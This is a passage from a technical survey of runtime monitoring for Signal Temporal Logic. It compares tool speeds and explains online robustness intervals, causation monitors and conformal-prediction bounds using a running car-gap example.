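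Linear time also depends on each predicate using the signal's values at only one instant. One extension of STL removes this restriction with a freeze operator, which stores the current value so that a later predicate can refer to it. The stored value can come from any sample, so a program may have to evaluate the rest of the formula once for each sample, or once for each pair of samples if two freeze operators are nested.

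In *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators*, Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024) speed up the computation of ρ by testing whether it is below a given threshold and repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With two nested freeze operators and 10,000 samples, their program took about 17 minutes to find ρ to within 2%. Breach took about 4 milliseconds for an ordinary "eventually" formula on a signal of the same length.

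### Breach and S-TaLiRo

The main alternative to Breach in 2013 was S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox that uses ρ to search for simulations that break a requirement. Such a search needs hundreds of robustness values, so the speed of each calculation matters. S-TaLiRo's original monitor, which repeatedly rewrote the formula, could take several minutes to compute one value for a formula of reasonable size on 10,000 samples (Yang, 2013, *Dynamic Programming algorithm for Computing Temporal Logic Robustness*).

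Fainekos, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of automotive control applications using S-TaLiRo*, presented a faster method based on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Yang refined it, and it became DP-TaLiRo. Donzé and colleagues compared DP-TaLiRo with Breach on random signals:

| Formula | DP-TaLiRo, 10,000 samples (s) | DP-TaLiRo, 100,000 samples (s) | Breach, 10,000 samples (s) | Breach, 100,000 samples (s) |
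|---|---|---|---|---|
| ♦[1,2] | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| ♦[1,31] | 0.28 | 27.3 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| U[1,2] | 46.8 | 486 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| U[1,31] | 46.7 | 505 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

At 100,000 samples, Breach was about 1,300 times faster than DP-TaLiRo for ♦[1,31] and about 2,300 times faster for U[1,31]. Breach's running time did not depend on the window, whereas DP-TaLiRo's time for "eventually" rose by about two thirds as the window grew. DP-TaLiRo also took a hundred times as long for "eventually" when the signal was ten times longer, although Yang expected its running time to be nearly linear. On signals of 100 samples, DP-TaLiRo was faster for "eventually", but both tools took only a few milliseconds or less.

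Breach's own developers ran this comparison, and the two tools solve slightly different problems. Breach joins the samples with straight lines, while DP-TaLiRo works only on the samples, which is easier. DP-TaLiRo also computes the distance from each reading to the set of allowed values, while Breach received precomputed predicate values. Donzé and colleagues note that this distance was trivial to compute for their predicates, so it cannot explain the whole difference. They did not compare nested formulas, because DP-TaLiRo's signals must keep the same number of points at every level of the formula.

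### Measurements from 2026

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, present a monitoring tool written in the Rust programming language and compare it with Breach and RTAMT. SENTIL also handles requirements about probabilities, but these tests used ordinary STL. It computes its sliding minima and maxima with the same kind of queue as Breach. The dense-time test used signals of 100,000 samples and asked for ρ at 1,000 instants:

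| Tool | Time (ms) | Treatment of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| SENTIL | 5.75 | interpolates between samples |
| Breach | 34 | joins samples with straight lines |
| RTAMT, in Python | 2,205 | holds each reading until the next |
| RTAMT, in C++ | 8,605 | uses only the samples, one at a time |

The RTAMT rows come from tools that do a different job. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that RTAMT's dense-time monitors assume a signal keeps its value until the next sample. For the car-gap recording, this gives ρ = 1 m, while joining the samples with straight lines gives 1/9 m. Quansah and Bonnah note that the C++ version of RTAMT is an online monitor, which updates its result after every sample, so its last place is little evidence of how fast it could process a complete recording at once.

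The gap between SENTIL and Breach is more informative, although SENTIL's developers measured it themselves and do not name the formula. They attribute it partly to MATLAB's slowness at running tight loops. This explanation is unconvincing because Donzé and colleagues wrote Breach's algorithm in C++. Breach's 34 ms is also close to the 20 ms it needed for "eventually" on 100,000 samples in 2013, though on different hardware and perhaps with a different formula. The 2013 algorithm is therefore within a factor of about six of a new tool designed for speed.

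The discrete-time tests of SENTIL and RTAMT are a cleaner comparison, because both tools returned identical robustness values. For five formulas on 100,000 samples, SENTIL took 8 to 17 ms and RTAMT took 280 to 941 ms. Both scaled linearly. For □[0,10](x < 5) on ten million samples, SENTIL took about 1.1 s and RTAMT 31 s. Either tool is fast enough for checking a single log, but the difference adds up in a search that evaluates thousands of simulated drives.

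### Computing many parts at once

Lemire's queue handles one reading after another, so it cannot make much use of a graphics processor, which does thousands of calculations at once. *ScanSTL* replaces the queue with an older method that divides the signal into blocks of the same length as the window. For the car's three-sample window, the blocks are (20, 14, 9), (12, 16, 18) and (17). Within each block, the program computes running maxima from left to right and from right to left. The window from 1 to 3 s contains 14 and 9 from one block and 12 from the next. The right-to-left maximum at 14 is 14 and the left-to-right maximum at 12 is 12, so the window's maximum is 14. Each window needs only one comparison because it never touches more than two blocks. The program can process all the blocks at the same time.

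For "until", ScanSTL summarises any stretch of samples with two numbers. A is the smallest value of φ in the stretch, and c is the value of "φ until ψ" if the switch has to happen within it. An earlier stretch (A₁, c₁) and the stretch that follows it (A₂, c₂) combine into

( min(A₁, A₂), max( c₁, min(A₁, c₂) ) ).

In the car recording, the samples at 3 and 4 s give (2, 1) for (gap ≥ 10) U (gap ≥ 15), and those at 5 and 6 s give (7, 3). Combining these pairs gives (2, 2), whose second number matches h = 2 m at t = 3 s in the backward pass. The program can combine neighbouring stretches in any order, as long as earlier samples stay on the left, so it can summarise different parts of the recording in parallel.

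On a current graphics processor, ScanSTL evaluated an "until" without a deadline at every one of about two million samples in under 0.1 ms. Computing the gradient of ρ, which an optimiser uses to adjust the signal, took under 0.25 ms. The paper compares these methods only with STLCG and STLCG++, two libraries that also compute gradients. STLCG works through the signal step by step. STLCG++ computes all the values at once by laying out copies of the signal and masking the entries outside each window. For an "until" whose window grows with the signal, its memory use grows with the cube of the signal's length.

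In a simulated task, a robot dog had to escort a person to safety, visit two places and return to its dock. An optimiser had to turn a plan that broke these rules into one that satisfied them. For 200-step plans, this took about 5 ms with ScanSTL, 462 ms with STLCG++ and 529 ms with STLCG. At 500 steps, it took about 7 ms with ScanSTL and 11 s with STLCG. STLCG++ had already exceeded a two-minute compilation limit at 300 steps.

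ScanSTL's advantage is smaller for simpler operators and shorter signals. On the graphics processor, STLCG++ was faster for "eventually" and "always" without deadlines at 128 and 512 samples. At 2,048 samples, ScanSTL was only about 1.2 times faster. ScanSTL also requires evenly spaced samples and ignores the times between them.

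## Computing the degree while the system runs

Three seconds into the car's recording, the gaps so far are 20, 14, 9 and 12 m. The robustness degree ρ of the car-gap rule is not yet determined, because the recovery window that opened at t = 2 has not closed and the rule also covers t = 4, which has no reading yet. If the next gap is 16 m and the drive continues as before, ρ will be 1 m. If the next gap is 14 m, ρ will be −1 m.

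Evaluating the formula after the run avoids the problem of missing samples, but the result comes too late to warn the robot. It also wastes time when a simulation that takes hours violates its requirement in the first minute. An online monitor can wait until the formula's horizon has passed, accept only formulas about the past, or report the range of values that ρ can still take. It can also forecast the missing samples, but then the result is only as reliable as the forecast.

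### Waiting for the horizon, or looking back

The horizon of a predicate is zero. "Always" and "eventually" add the end of their time interval to the horizon of the formula inside them. "And", "or" and "implies" take the largest horizon among their parts. In the car-gap rule □[0,4]( (gap below 10) → ♦[0,2](gap ≥ 15) ), the implication has a horizon of 2 s, so the whole rule has a horizon of 4 + 2 = 6 s.

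On a real drive, the "always" has no natural end, so it makes sense to monitor the implication at every instant. RTAMT rewrites such a formula so that it refers only to the past, which Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020) call pastification in *RTAMT: Online Robustness Monitors from STL*. The implication becomes "if the gap was below 10 m exactly two seconds ago, it has been at least 15 m at some point in the last two seconds". At t = 4, the new formula has the value the old one had at t = 2, which is 1 m. On the car's recording, the monitor reports nothing useful for the first two seconds and then 10, 4, 1, 3 and 6 m.

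The delay always equals the full horizon, even when the outcome is clear earlier. The 20 m gap at t = 0 means that no recovery is due, but the value for that instant is not available until 2 s. MSTLO has an "eager" mode that returns yes or no as soon as the samples determine the answer, but it does not return a margin.

Reelay accepts only past-time formulas, whose operators are backward versions of the usual ones. "Once" corresponds to "eventually", "historically" to "always", and "since" to "until". The value at each instant is final immediately because it depends only on samples that have already arrived. In one example from *Reelay*, a home robot must warn people about an open door if the door has been open for the last five minutes and nothing is suppressing the warning.

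A monitor can check the door rule without waiting because its trigger is in the past and the response is due now. In the car-gap rule, the response comes after the trigger, so writing the rule in the past tense keeps the two-second wait and puts it in the formula.

### The robust satisfaction interval

*Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) defines the robust satisfaction interval, which bounds the values that ρ can still take while a recording is unfinished. The interval runs from the infimum to the supremum of ρ over every possible continuation of the recording. However the recording continues, the formula will hold if the lower end is above 0 and be violated if the upper end is below 0.

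Since there are infinitely many continuations, a program cannot try them all. Deshmukh and colleagues use the ordinary rules for ρ, but with intervals instead of numbers:

- A predicate at an instant with a sample has the interval [f(x), f(x)], which contains one number.
- A predicate at an instant without a sample has the whole range of f, from its lowest possible value to its highest.
- Negation turns [l, u] into [−u, −l].
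- "And" and "always" take the smallest lower end and the smallest upper end.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the largest lower end and the largest upper end.

"Until" combines these steps in the same way as it does for numbers.

Suppose the gap is always between 0 and 100 m. If a gap has not been measured yet, gap − 10 lies in [−10, 90] and gap − 15 lies in [−15, 85]. After each new sample, the table shows the interval for the implication at each instant and for the whole rule. A single number means both ends of the interval are equal.

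| After the sample at | Implication at 0 s | at 1 s | at 2 s | at 3 s | at 4 s | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (20 m) | [10, 85] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 85] |
| 1 s (14 m) | [10, 85] | [4, 85] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 85] |
| 2 s (9 m) | 10 | [4, 85] | [−1, 85] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 10] |
| 3 s (12 m) | 10 | 4 | [−1, 85] | [2, 85] | [−10, 90] | [−10, 4] |
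| 4 s (16 m) | 10 | 4 | 1 | [2, 85] | [6, 85] | [1, 1] |

At 2 s, the first recovery window closes and the implication at t = 0 gets its final value of 10 m. The rule's value is the minimum over all the implications, so it cannot exceed 10 m. At 4 s, the implication at t = 2 is final at 1 m, and the two implications still open cannot fall below 2 and 6 m. The minimum is therefore 1 m whatever the gaps at 5 and 6 s are, so the monitor has the exact value of ρ two seconds before the horizon ends.

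A verdict can also become certain before its margin does. For the simpler rule □[0,4](gap ≥ 10), the 9 m reading at 2 s gives the interval [−10, −1]. The car has broken the rule by at least 1 m, and a smaller gap later could make the violation worse.

Deshmukh and colleagues claim that the recursion computes exactly the interval they define. Their proof only shows that the computed interval contains every possible value of ρ, and for some formulas it is too wide. For example, at an instant without a sample, the true ρ of "gap ≥ 15 or gap below 15" is the distance between the gap and 15 m, between 0 and 85 m. The recursion gives [−15, 85], because it treats both parts as if they could be far below zero at once. The extra width makes the monitor slower to reach a verdict but never makes the verdict wrong. For the car-gap rule the interval is exact, since a larger gap never lowers ρ. Setting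 all unseen gaps to 0 m gives the lower end, and setting them to 100 m gives the upper end.

The recursion also does not account for how fast a quantity can change. After the 3 s sample, it allows the gap to jump from 12 m to 0 or 100 m in one second. If the gap could change by at most 6 m per second, ρ could only end up between −4 and 3 m, but the recursion gives [−10, 4]. If a quantity has no known minimum or maximum, its range is infinite. In the car example, this would replace every −10 and 85 in the last column with −∞ and +∞, but the result would still settle at 4 s.

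### What the monitor has to store

Deshmukh and colleagues store a list of intervals, called a worklist, at each node of the formula's parse tree. This avoids applying the recursion to the whole recording after every sample, which would repeat most of the work and require keeping every reading.

Each node also has a time horizon, which here means the set of instants at which the formula needs that node's value. The node at the top is needed only at t = 0. A temporal operator adds its own time interval to the horizon it passes down, and the other operators pass their horizon down unchanged. These are the horizons for the car-gap rule, with the worklists after the sample at 3 s:

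| Node | Instants needed | Worklist after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| □[0,4] | 0 s | [−10, 4] |
| implication | 0 to 4 s | 10, 4, [−1, 85], [2, 85], [−10, 90] |
| ♦[0,2] | 0 to 4 s | 5, −1, [−3, 85], [−3, 85], [−15, 85] |
| gap below 10 | 0 to 4 s | −10, −4, 1, −2, [−90, 10] |
| gap ≥ 15 | 0 to 6 s | 5, −1, −6, −3, then [−15, 85] three times |

When the 16 m reading arrives at 4 s, the program updates the two predicate lists first, then the operators above them. The entry for "gap ≥ 15" becomes 1, which sets the "eventually" at t = 2 to 1, then the implication at t = 2, and finally the whole rule. The program ignores readings outside a node's horizon, so it never adds the gaps at 5 and 6 s to the list for "gap below 10".

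For "eventually" and "always", the algorithm uses the same sliding-window queue as offline monitoring, but keeps one for the lower ends and one for the upper ends. Entries whose lower and upper ends are equal are final, so the program can skip them. The lists stay finite because Deshmukh and colleagues assume a minimum time between samples. The memory needed then depends on the formula's horizon and the sampling rate, but not on the length of the drive.

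### Stopping simulations early

The interval can save computing time because a simulation can stop once the verdict is certain. In a model of an engine's fuel control, the air-fuel ratio could not stay more than 0.1 away from its target for longer than five seconds. The horizon was 35 s. The interval became positive shortly after 30 s and shrank to a single number at 33.5 s.

Deshmukh and colleagues then tested early stopping on a diesel engine model with more than 3,000 blocks, which took five seconds to simulate one second of operation. They checked a requirement on overshoot and one on settling time, using 1,000 runs for each of several choices of thresholds and time limits. Without early stopping, each set of 1,000 runs took about 33.4 hours.

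| Requirement | Runs stopped early | Hours with early stopping | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| overshoot, setting 1 | 801 | 26.2 | 22% |
| overshoot, setting 2 | 239 | 30.6 | 8% |
| overshoot, setting 3 | 0 | 33.4 | none |
| settling, setting 4 | 595 | 27.0 | 19% |
| settling, setting 5 | 417 | 30.6 | 8% |

The third setting needed the whole signal, so no run could save time by stopping early. The time spent on monitoring alone was less than 0.2% of the simulation time.

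In the second case study, an automatic grader for an online course simulates students' robot controllers and looks for typical faults. One formula detects a robot stuck against an obstacle by checking whether a bump sensor stays on for five seconds. Over nine such checks, early stopping saved 259 of 2,598 minutes of simulation, or 10%, and the monitor took about 31 minutes.

In the paper's detailed results, only six of the fourteen experiments saved more than 10%, and the overhead exceeded 1% in two of the nine grading checks. In one of these checks, the monitor took 25 minutes to save six minutes of simulation. The paper's summary is more favourable, reporting savings of 10–20% in a majority of experiments and an overhead below 1%. The savings depend mainly on how often the requirement's outcome is settled early, so the method works best for slow simulations and requirements that many runs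 violate.

### Requirements without a deadline

The interval is useless for many formulas without time limits. Suppose the gap must return to 15 m at some later time whenever it drops below 10 m. Future gaps could all be 0 m or all be 100 m no matter how long the car has been driving, so the interval stays at [−10, 85].

For such formulas, Deshmukh and colleagues define a nominal robustness, which evaluates the formula as if the recording ended at the latest sample. This value is easy to update. For the rule without a deadline, the new value is

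max( gap − 15, min( gap − 10, old value ) ),

where "gap" is the latest reading and the old value starts at +∞. On the car's recording, this gives 10, 4, −1, −1, 1, 3 and 3 m. The value is negative at 2 and 3 s, while the car has still to recover, and becomes positive again at 4 s. Unlike an interval that lies entirely below 0, a negative nominal value does not prove a violation.

Here the monitor stores just one number. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that for each formula without time limits, a fixed number of stored values is enough, however long the recording. The nominal value can always be written as a maximum of terms, each combining the latest sample with a stored summary of the past. The number of summaries can grow quickly with the formula, because an "always" can turn k of them into as many as 2^k. The examples in their paper need far fewer. For instance, "always eventually x > 0"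 needs none, because its nominal value is the latest x.

The theorem refers to the robust satisfaction interval, but its proof is about nominal robustness. Deshmukh and colleagues only sketch the extension to formulas that mix operators with and without time limits. The extended method first rewrites the formula so that no operator without a time limit is inside one with a time limit, then keeps separate worklists for the most recent part of the signal.

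### After the first violation

The interval can only shrink, so a monitor for an "always" rule can stop registering new violations after the first. If the gap at 4 s is 14 m, the interval becomes [−1, −1], and no later reading can change it, even though the gap recovers to 18 m a second later. If the rule ran for an hour, the upper end would stay at −1 m until a worse violation occurred, and the monitor would miss milder ones.

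This correctly answers whether the whole drive satisfies the rule, but a driver or supervising program also needs to know what is happening now. One remedy is to reset the monitor after each violation. This detects every new violation, but Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) found in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* that it doesn't show how severity changes during a violation.

They propose monitoring causes instead. Their Boolean causation monitor collects the predicate values responsible for a violation and reports whether the latest sample is among them. When the drive with the 14 m reading breaks the car-gap rule at 4 s, the responsible values are the gap below 10 m at 2 s and the gaps below 15 m at 2, 3 and 4 s. The monitor therefore reports the sample at 4 s as a violation cause. It reports the 18 m gap at 5 s as irrelevant, which marks the end of the violation.

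The quantitative version reports how far the latest sample is from being such a cause. A negative distance means that it is one.

| Time of the latest sample (s) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper end of the interval (m) | 10 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| distance from causing a violation (m) | 10 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Boolean causation monitor | irrelevant | irrelevant | cause | irrelevant | irrelevant |

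Zhang and colleagues prove that the lowest distance so far always equals the upper end of the interval, so the new monitor loses no information. A matching distance for satisfaction gives the lower end.

For the car-gap rule, the distances in the table are the values of the implication whose deadline has just passed. A delayed monitor for the implication alone reports the same numbers. So for rules of this common form, the gain is mostly convenience, because the engineer doesn't have to take the formula apart. The Boolean monitor also identifies which readings were responsible.

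Zhang and colleagues tested the monitors on a fuel control model and an automatic transmission model, with ten random inputs for each of four requirements. In one fuel control run, the interval monitor detected the first violation but missed four later ones, while both causation monitors, quantitative and Boolean, found all five. The quantitative monitor took 2–3% longer than the interval monitor for two simple requirements and nearly twice as long for two requirements with a trigger and a response. The Boolean monitor took up to six times as long. Even so, monitoring never took more than about 9% of the total run time, which was roughly one second per simulation.

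### What the tools report and how fast they are

The developers of MSTLO compared their library with RTAMT on the formula □[0,1000](x > 0.5 → ♦[0,100](x < 0)), using 20,000 samples taken one second apart. The horizon is 1,100 s. Thomsen and colleagues give these average times on a laptop:

| Tool and mode | What it reports | When | Time per sample (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTLO, delayed | ρ | after the horizon | 0.287 |
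| MSTLO, eager | yes or no | once the verdict is certain | 0.268 |
| MSTLO, interval | robust satisfaction interval | at every sample | 469 |
| RTAMT, discrete time | ρ | after the horizon | 4.76 |
| RTAMT, dense time | ρ | after the horizon | 77.3 |

In MSTLO, the interval takes about 1,600 times as much computation as the delayed value. A new sample can change the provisional value at every instant whose window is still open, while a delayed monitor computes each value only once. Thomsen and colleagues add that the sliding-window queue can discard fewer entries when the entries are overlapping intervals. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this problem by using two separate queues.

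Whether the computing time matters depends on the sampling rate. At 100 samples a second, the interval monitor would use about 5% of the available time for this formula. For an "until" with a window of 1,000 samples, it needs 2,730 µs per sample, or 27% of the time. Computing the delayed value for the same "until" formula takes 4.39 µs, so a system that can tolerate the delay can monitor many more requirements at once.

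Breach also computes intervals, but only for one fixed starting time, which suits a simulation of known length. MSTLO treats each new sample as a starting time and produces results for it, which a robot that runs all day needs.

The only comparison of Reelay with RTAMT also comes from Reelay's developer. *Reelay* reports that computing robustness takes 0.4 to 1.4 µs per message in its C++ version and 2.5 to 5.2 µs in its Python version, almost independent of the formula's time limits. The RTAMT program took 15 to 165 µs on the formulas it finished and timed out on all three formulas with a trigger and a response. The fairest comparison is between the two Python programs, because both read the same kind of text log, and Reelay's was about 6 to 57 times faster. The MSTLO and Reelay tests used different formulas and machines, so they do not show which of the two is faster.

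RTAMT's developers timed one update of an "always" over a window of k samples. With k = 10,000, it took 0.8 ms in C++ and 29 ms in Python. With k = 1,000,000, it took 46 ms in C++ and 72 s in Python. Besides ρ, RTAMT can measure how far the inputs alone satisfy a formula, if an engineer marks which signals are inputs and which are outputs. For a rule that every request must receive a grant, this value is positive if no request ever arrived, so the engineer can tell that the rule held vacuously. An extension connects RTAMT to ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, and subscribes to the messages that a formula needs.

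Dündar and Ulus (2026), in *RyBench*, warn that isolated speed figures are hard to compare because they also depend on how the data is encoded and delivered. For example, Reelay took 0.44 µs per message to check one yes/no rule with a trigger and a response when reading text, but 0.17 µs when reading binary data, so more than half of the time in the text run went on reading the text.

Monitors can also run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. In 2015, Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues described a way to translate STL formulas into FPGA monitors. Deshmukh and colleagues list an FPGA version of their interval monitor as future work. The comparisons above cover only software monitors, so they do not show how much faster FPGA monitors would be.

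Sometimes the signal and the formula belong to different companies, and neither wants to reveal its own. Koll and colleagues use a cryptographic protocol in which a system's designer supplies the signal and a tester supplies the formula. If both follow the protocol, they learn only ρ. For 250 samples, the main computation takes 1.59 s, or 0.13 s if the formula has no time limits. The protocol needs the complete recording, so it does not yet work on a running system. Banno and colleagues' scheme uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot decrypt, but the scheme covers only a restricted class of LTL formulas.

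## When measurements are uncertain or the future must be predicted

A distance sensor's reading of 16 m gives the true gap only approximately, and a forecast of the gap two seconds from now is even less certain. A robustness degree ρ computed from such values is therefore an estimate. If the errors have known bounds, the monitor can compute guaranteed bounds on ρ. If only the sizes of errors in earlier runs are known, the monitor can compute a lower bound on ρ that holds with a chosen probability.

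### Intervals for the current readings

The perturbation theorem uses one error limit for every reading, but many sensors are less accurate at some moments than at others. A monitor can instead store an interval for each reading and find the lowest and highest values that each predicate can take within it. It then combines these ranges with the same rules as for robust satisfaction intervals, where the unknown values were future samples. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhong, Jordan and Provost (2021) and Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) with developing interval semantics of this kind for STL.

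Suppose every reading in the car's recording can be off by up to 0.5 m, except the one at 4 s, which can be off by up to 2 m because a truck is throwing up spray.

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap (m) | 20 ± 0.5 | 14 ± 0.5 | 9 ± 0.5 | 12 ± 0.5 | 16 ± 2 | 18 ± 0.5 | 17 ± 0.5 |
| gap − 10 | [9.5, 10.5] | [3.5, 4.5] | [−1.5, −0.5] | [1.5, 2.5] | [4, 8] | – | – |
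| largest gap in the next 2 s, minus 15 | [4.5, 5.5] | [−1.5, −0.5] | [−1, 3] | [2.5, 3.5] | [2.5, 3.5] | – | – |
| the larger of the two | [9.5, 10.5] | [3.5, 4.5] | [−1, 3] | [2.5, 3.5] | [4, 8] | – | – |

In the bottom row, the smallest lower end is −1 m and the smallest upper end is 3 m, so ρ is between −1 and 3 m and the verdict is unknown. The measured gap of 16 m at 4 s satisfies the rule, but the true gap could be as small as 14 m, which would violate it. If the 2 m error affects the reading at 0 s instead, ρ is between 0.5 and 1.5 m and the verdict is a certain "yes". With a single error limit of 2 m for all readings, the perturbation theorem gives no verdict in either case, because the measured ρ is only 1 m.

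For sensors whose errors have no hard limit, Quansah and Bonnah estimate a probability instead. Their tool, SENTIL, computes the errors in previously recorded pairs of true and measured values, fits a probability distribution to these errors, and uses it to generate many candidate signals that could have produced the current readings. The share of candidates with ρ above 0 estimates the probability that the formula holds. By the bound they use, about 18,400 candidates keep this estimate within one percentage point of the exact answer with 95% confidence. More candidates reduce only the sampling error, so they cannot correct an estimate that uses an error distribution from dry days when the car is driving in rain.

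### From calibration runs to a bound on ρ

Three seconds into the car's drive, the robust satisfaction interval is [−10, 4], because it allows for every possible gap at 4, 5 and 6 s. A neural network trained on earlier drives can forecast those three gaps, but its forecast has no reliable error bound.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictor's errors on earlier data into a bound on its next error. It works with any predictor and any distribution of errors. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to ρ in five steps:

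1. Record many runs of the system and split them into training runs and calibration runs.
2. Train a predictor on the training runs. From the samples up to the present time t, it forecasts the remaining samples that the formula needs.
3. For each calibration run, compute ρ twice, once from the samples up to t followed by the forecast, and once from the full recording. The run's score is the predicted ρ minus the actual ρ, so a positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
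4. Choose an allowed failure probability δ. Sort the k scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position p, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. Call this score C. If p is larger than k, C is infinite.
5. On a new run, compute the predicted ρ at time t and subtract C.

The result is a lower bound on the actual ρ that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is above zero, the run will satisfy the formula with at least that probability.

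Suppose nine calibration drives give the scores −1.2, −0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6 m. On a new drive, the gaps up to 3 s are again 20, 14, 9 and 12 m, and the predictor forecasts that the next three will be 17.5, 18 and 17 m. The predicted ρ of the car-gap rule is 2.5 m, set by the recovery to 17.5 m at 4 s.

| Allowed failure probability δ | Position p | C (m) | Lower bound on ρ (m) |
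|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| 5% | 10 | ∞ | −∞ |

The rule for p comes from a ranking argument. If the new drive comes from the same source as the nine calibration drives, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth of the nine calibration scores. A 5% failure probability needs at least 19 calibration drives, because with fewer, the new score has more than a 5% chance of exceeding all the calibration scores.

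The 80% is an average over all drives and over the random choice of calibration drives, so it need not hold for each kind of drive. If one drive in five is in rain, the bound could fail on every rainy drive and still hold on 80% overall. The guarantee also applies only to a single time t chosen in advance. If a monitor repeats the calculation every second, each new bound can fail, so the probability that all of them hold is lower.

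### Calibrating ρ or calibrating the states

Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method, because it calibrates the error in ρ. Their indirect method calibrates the errors in the forecast states. For each future sample time, the score is the distance between the forecast state and the actual one, and the calibration runs give a limit on that distance. The monitor finds the worst value of each predicate among the states within that limit of the forecast, then applies the usual rules for ρ. A negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one, so an engineer first has to rewrite the formula without negations, which is always possible.

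All the limits have to hold at once. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so the method divides δ by the number of future samples. The car at 3 s has three future samples, so a δ of 20% leaves about 6.7% for each. This takes at least 14 calibration drives, while the direct method needs four. Suppose a larger set of drives gives limits of 2, 2.5 and 3 m at 4, 5 and 6 s. The gaps at those times could then be as small as 15.5, 15.5 and 14 m, and the lower bound on ρ is 0.5 m.

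The direct method usually gives a higher bound, and the number of calibration runs it needs does not grow with the number of future samples. With δ = 5% and 200 future samples, the indirect method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, while the direct method still needs 19. The indirect method gives more information, because it shows which predicate might fail and when. In the example, the recovery at 4 s sets the bound. The indirect method's state limits also work for other formulas over the same period, while the direct method needs new scores for each formula. Neither method needs a new predictor when the formula changes.

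### Tests on a simulated aircraft and a simulated car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of the F-16 fighter aircraft performing a ground-avoidance manoeuvre from random starting conditions. The formula required an altitude of at least 750 m for the next 200 samples, or two seconds. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, on 1,520 runs, then used 5,680 runs for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 5%. The direct method's lower bound was correct in 96 of the 100 test runs. Neither method certified a run that broke the requirement. The indirect method's bounds were more conservative.

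The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, and two neural-network controllers that steer a car through a long left turn. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, which marks the states from which the car can stay safe. Random noise disturbed the controls. Each controller had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, too few for the indirect method. One rule limited the car's distance from the lane centre to 2.25 m after the first 10 s. The other required that whenever this distance reached 1.25 m, the car get back within 1.25 m in the next 5 s and then stay there for 5 s.

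| Controller | Rule | Runs in which the bound was correct (of 100) | Runs certified that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | stay within 2.25 m | 95 | 1 |
| imitation | return to within 1.25 m | 98 | 1 |
| barrier function | stay within 2.25 m | 95 | 0 |
| barrier function | return to within 1.25 m | 92 | 2 |

The count of 92 correct bounds, against a target of 95, is not evidence against the method, because chance alone typically shifts the count by about two in 100 runs. The low number of false certificates is weaker evidence that the monitor is useful, because a monitor that never certifies anything would also have no false certificates.

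### When deployment differs from calibration

Both methods assume that new runs come from the same probability distribution as the calibration runs. A car calibrated in a simulator and driven on a road breaks this assumption.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to deployments that differ from calibration by a limited amount. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance ε, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the score stays below C in 90% of simulated drives and ε is 0.1, it stays below C in at least 80% of real ones. The monitor therefore calibrates for a probability of 1 − δ + ε instead of 1 − δ. In the nine-drive example with δ = 20%, an ε of 0.1 raises C from 1.3 to 2.6 m and lowers the bound on ρ from 1.2 to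 −0.1 m. If ε is as large as δ, C is infinite however many calibration runs there are.

The indirect method can also avoid dividing δ among the future times. The forecast error of each run at each future time is divided by the largest error seen at that time in a separate set of runs, and the run's score is the largest of these ratios. A single limit on this score bounds the errors at all future times at once.

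In one test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to a simulated F-16 flight and made the noise about 17% stronger in deployment than in calibration. They estimated ε at 0.142 and aimed for 80% coverage. The direct method reached that target only with the correction, while the indirect methods were already conservative enough to reach it without one.

In another test, a simulated robot arm had to show a box to an inspector, move slowly near that person and then put the box down at its target. In deployment, the region of possible starting positions moved by 1 cm along each of two axes. The region was 20 cm long on each axis, so the shift gives an ε of about 0.1 for the runs as a whole, which would rule out any guarantee with δ = 5%. But the distributions of the scores can differ less than those of the runs. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from the scores and got 0.051 for the direct method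 and 0.076 for the indirect ones.

These estimates used 800 runs from deployment, enough for an engineer to calibrate on directly. Without deployment runs, an engineer has to guess ε. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice, but the guarantee then depends on how good the guess is.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, instead weight each calibration run by how much more or less likely it is in deployment. Their method also needs some deployment data, and it learns STL formulas from recordings rather than monitoring a running system.

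### When people react to the system

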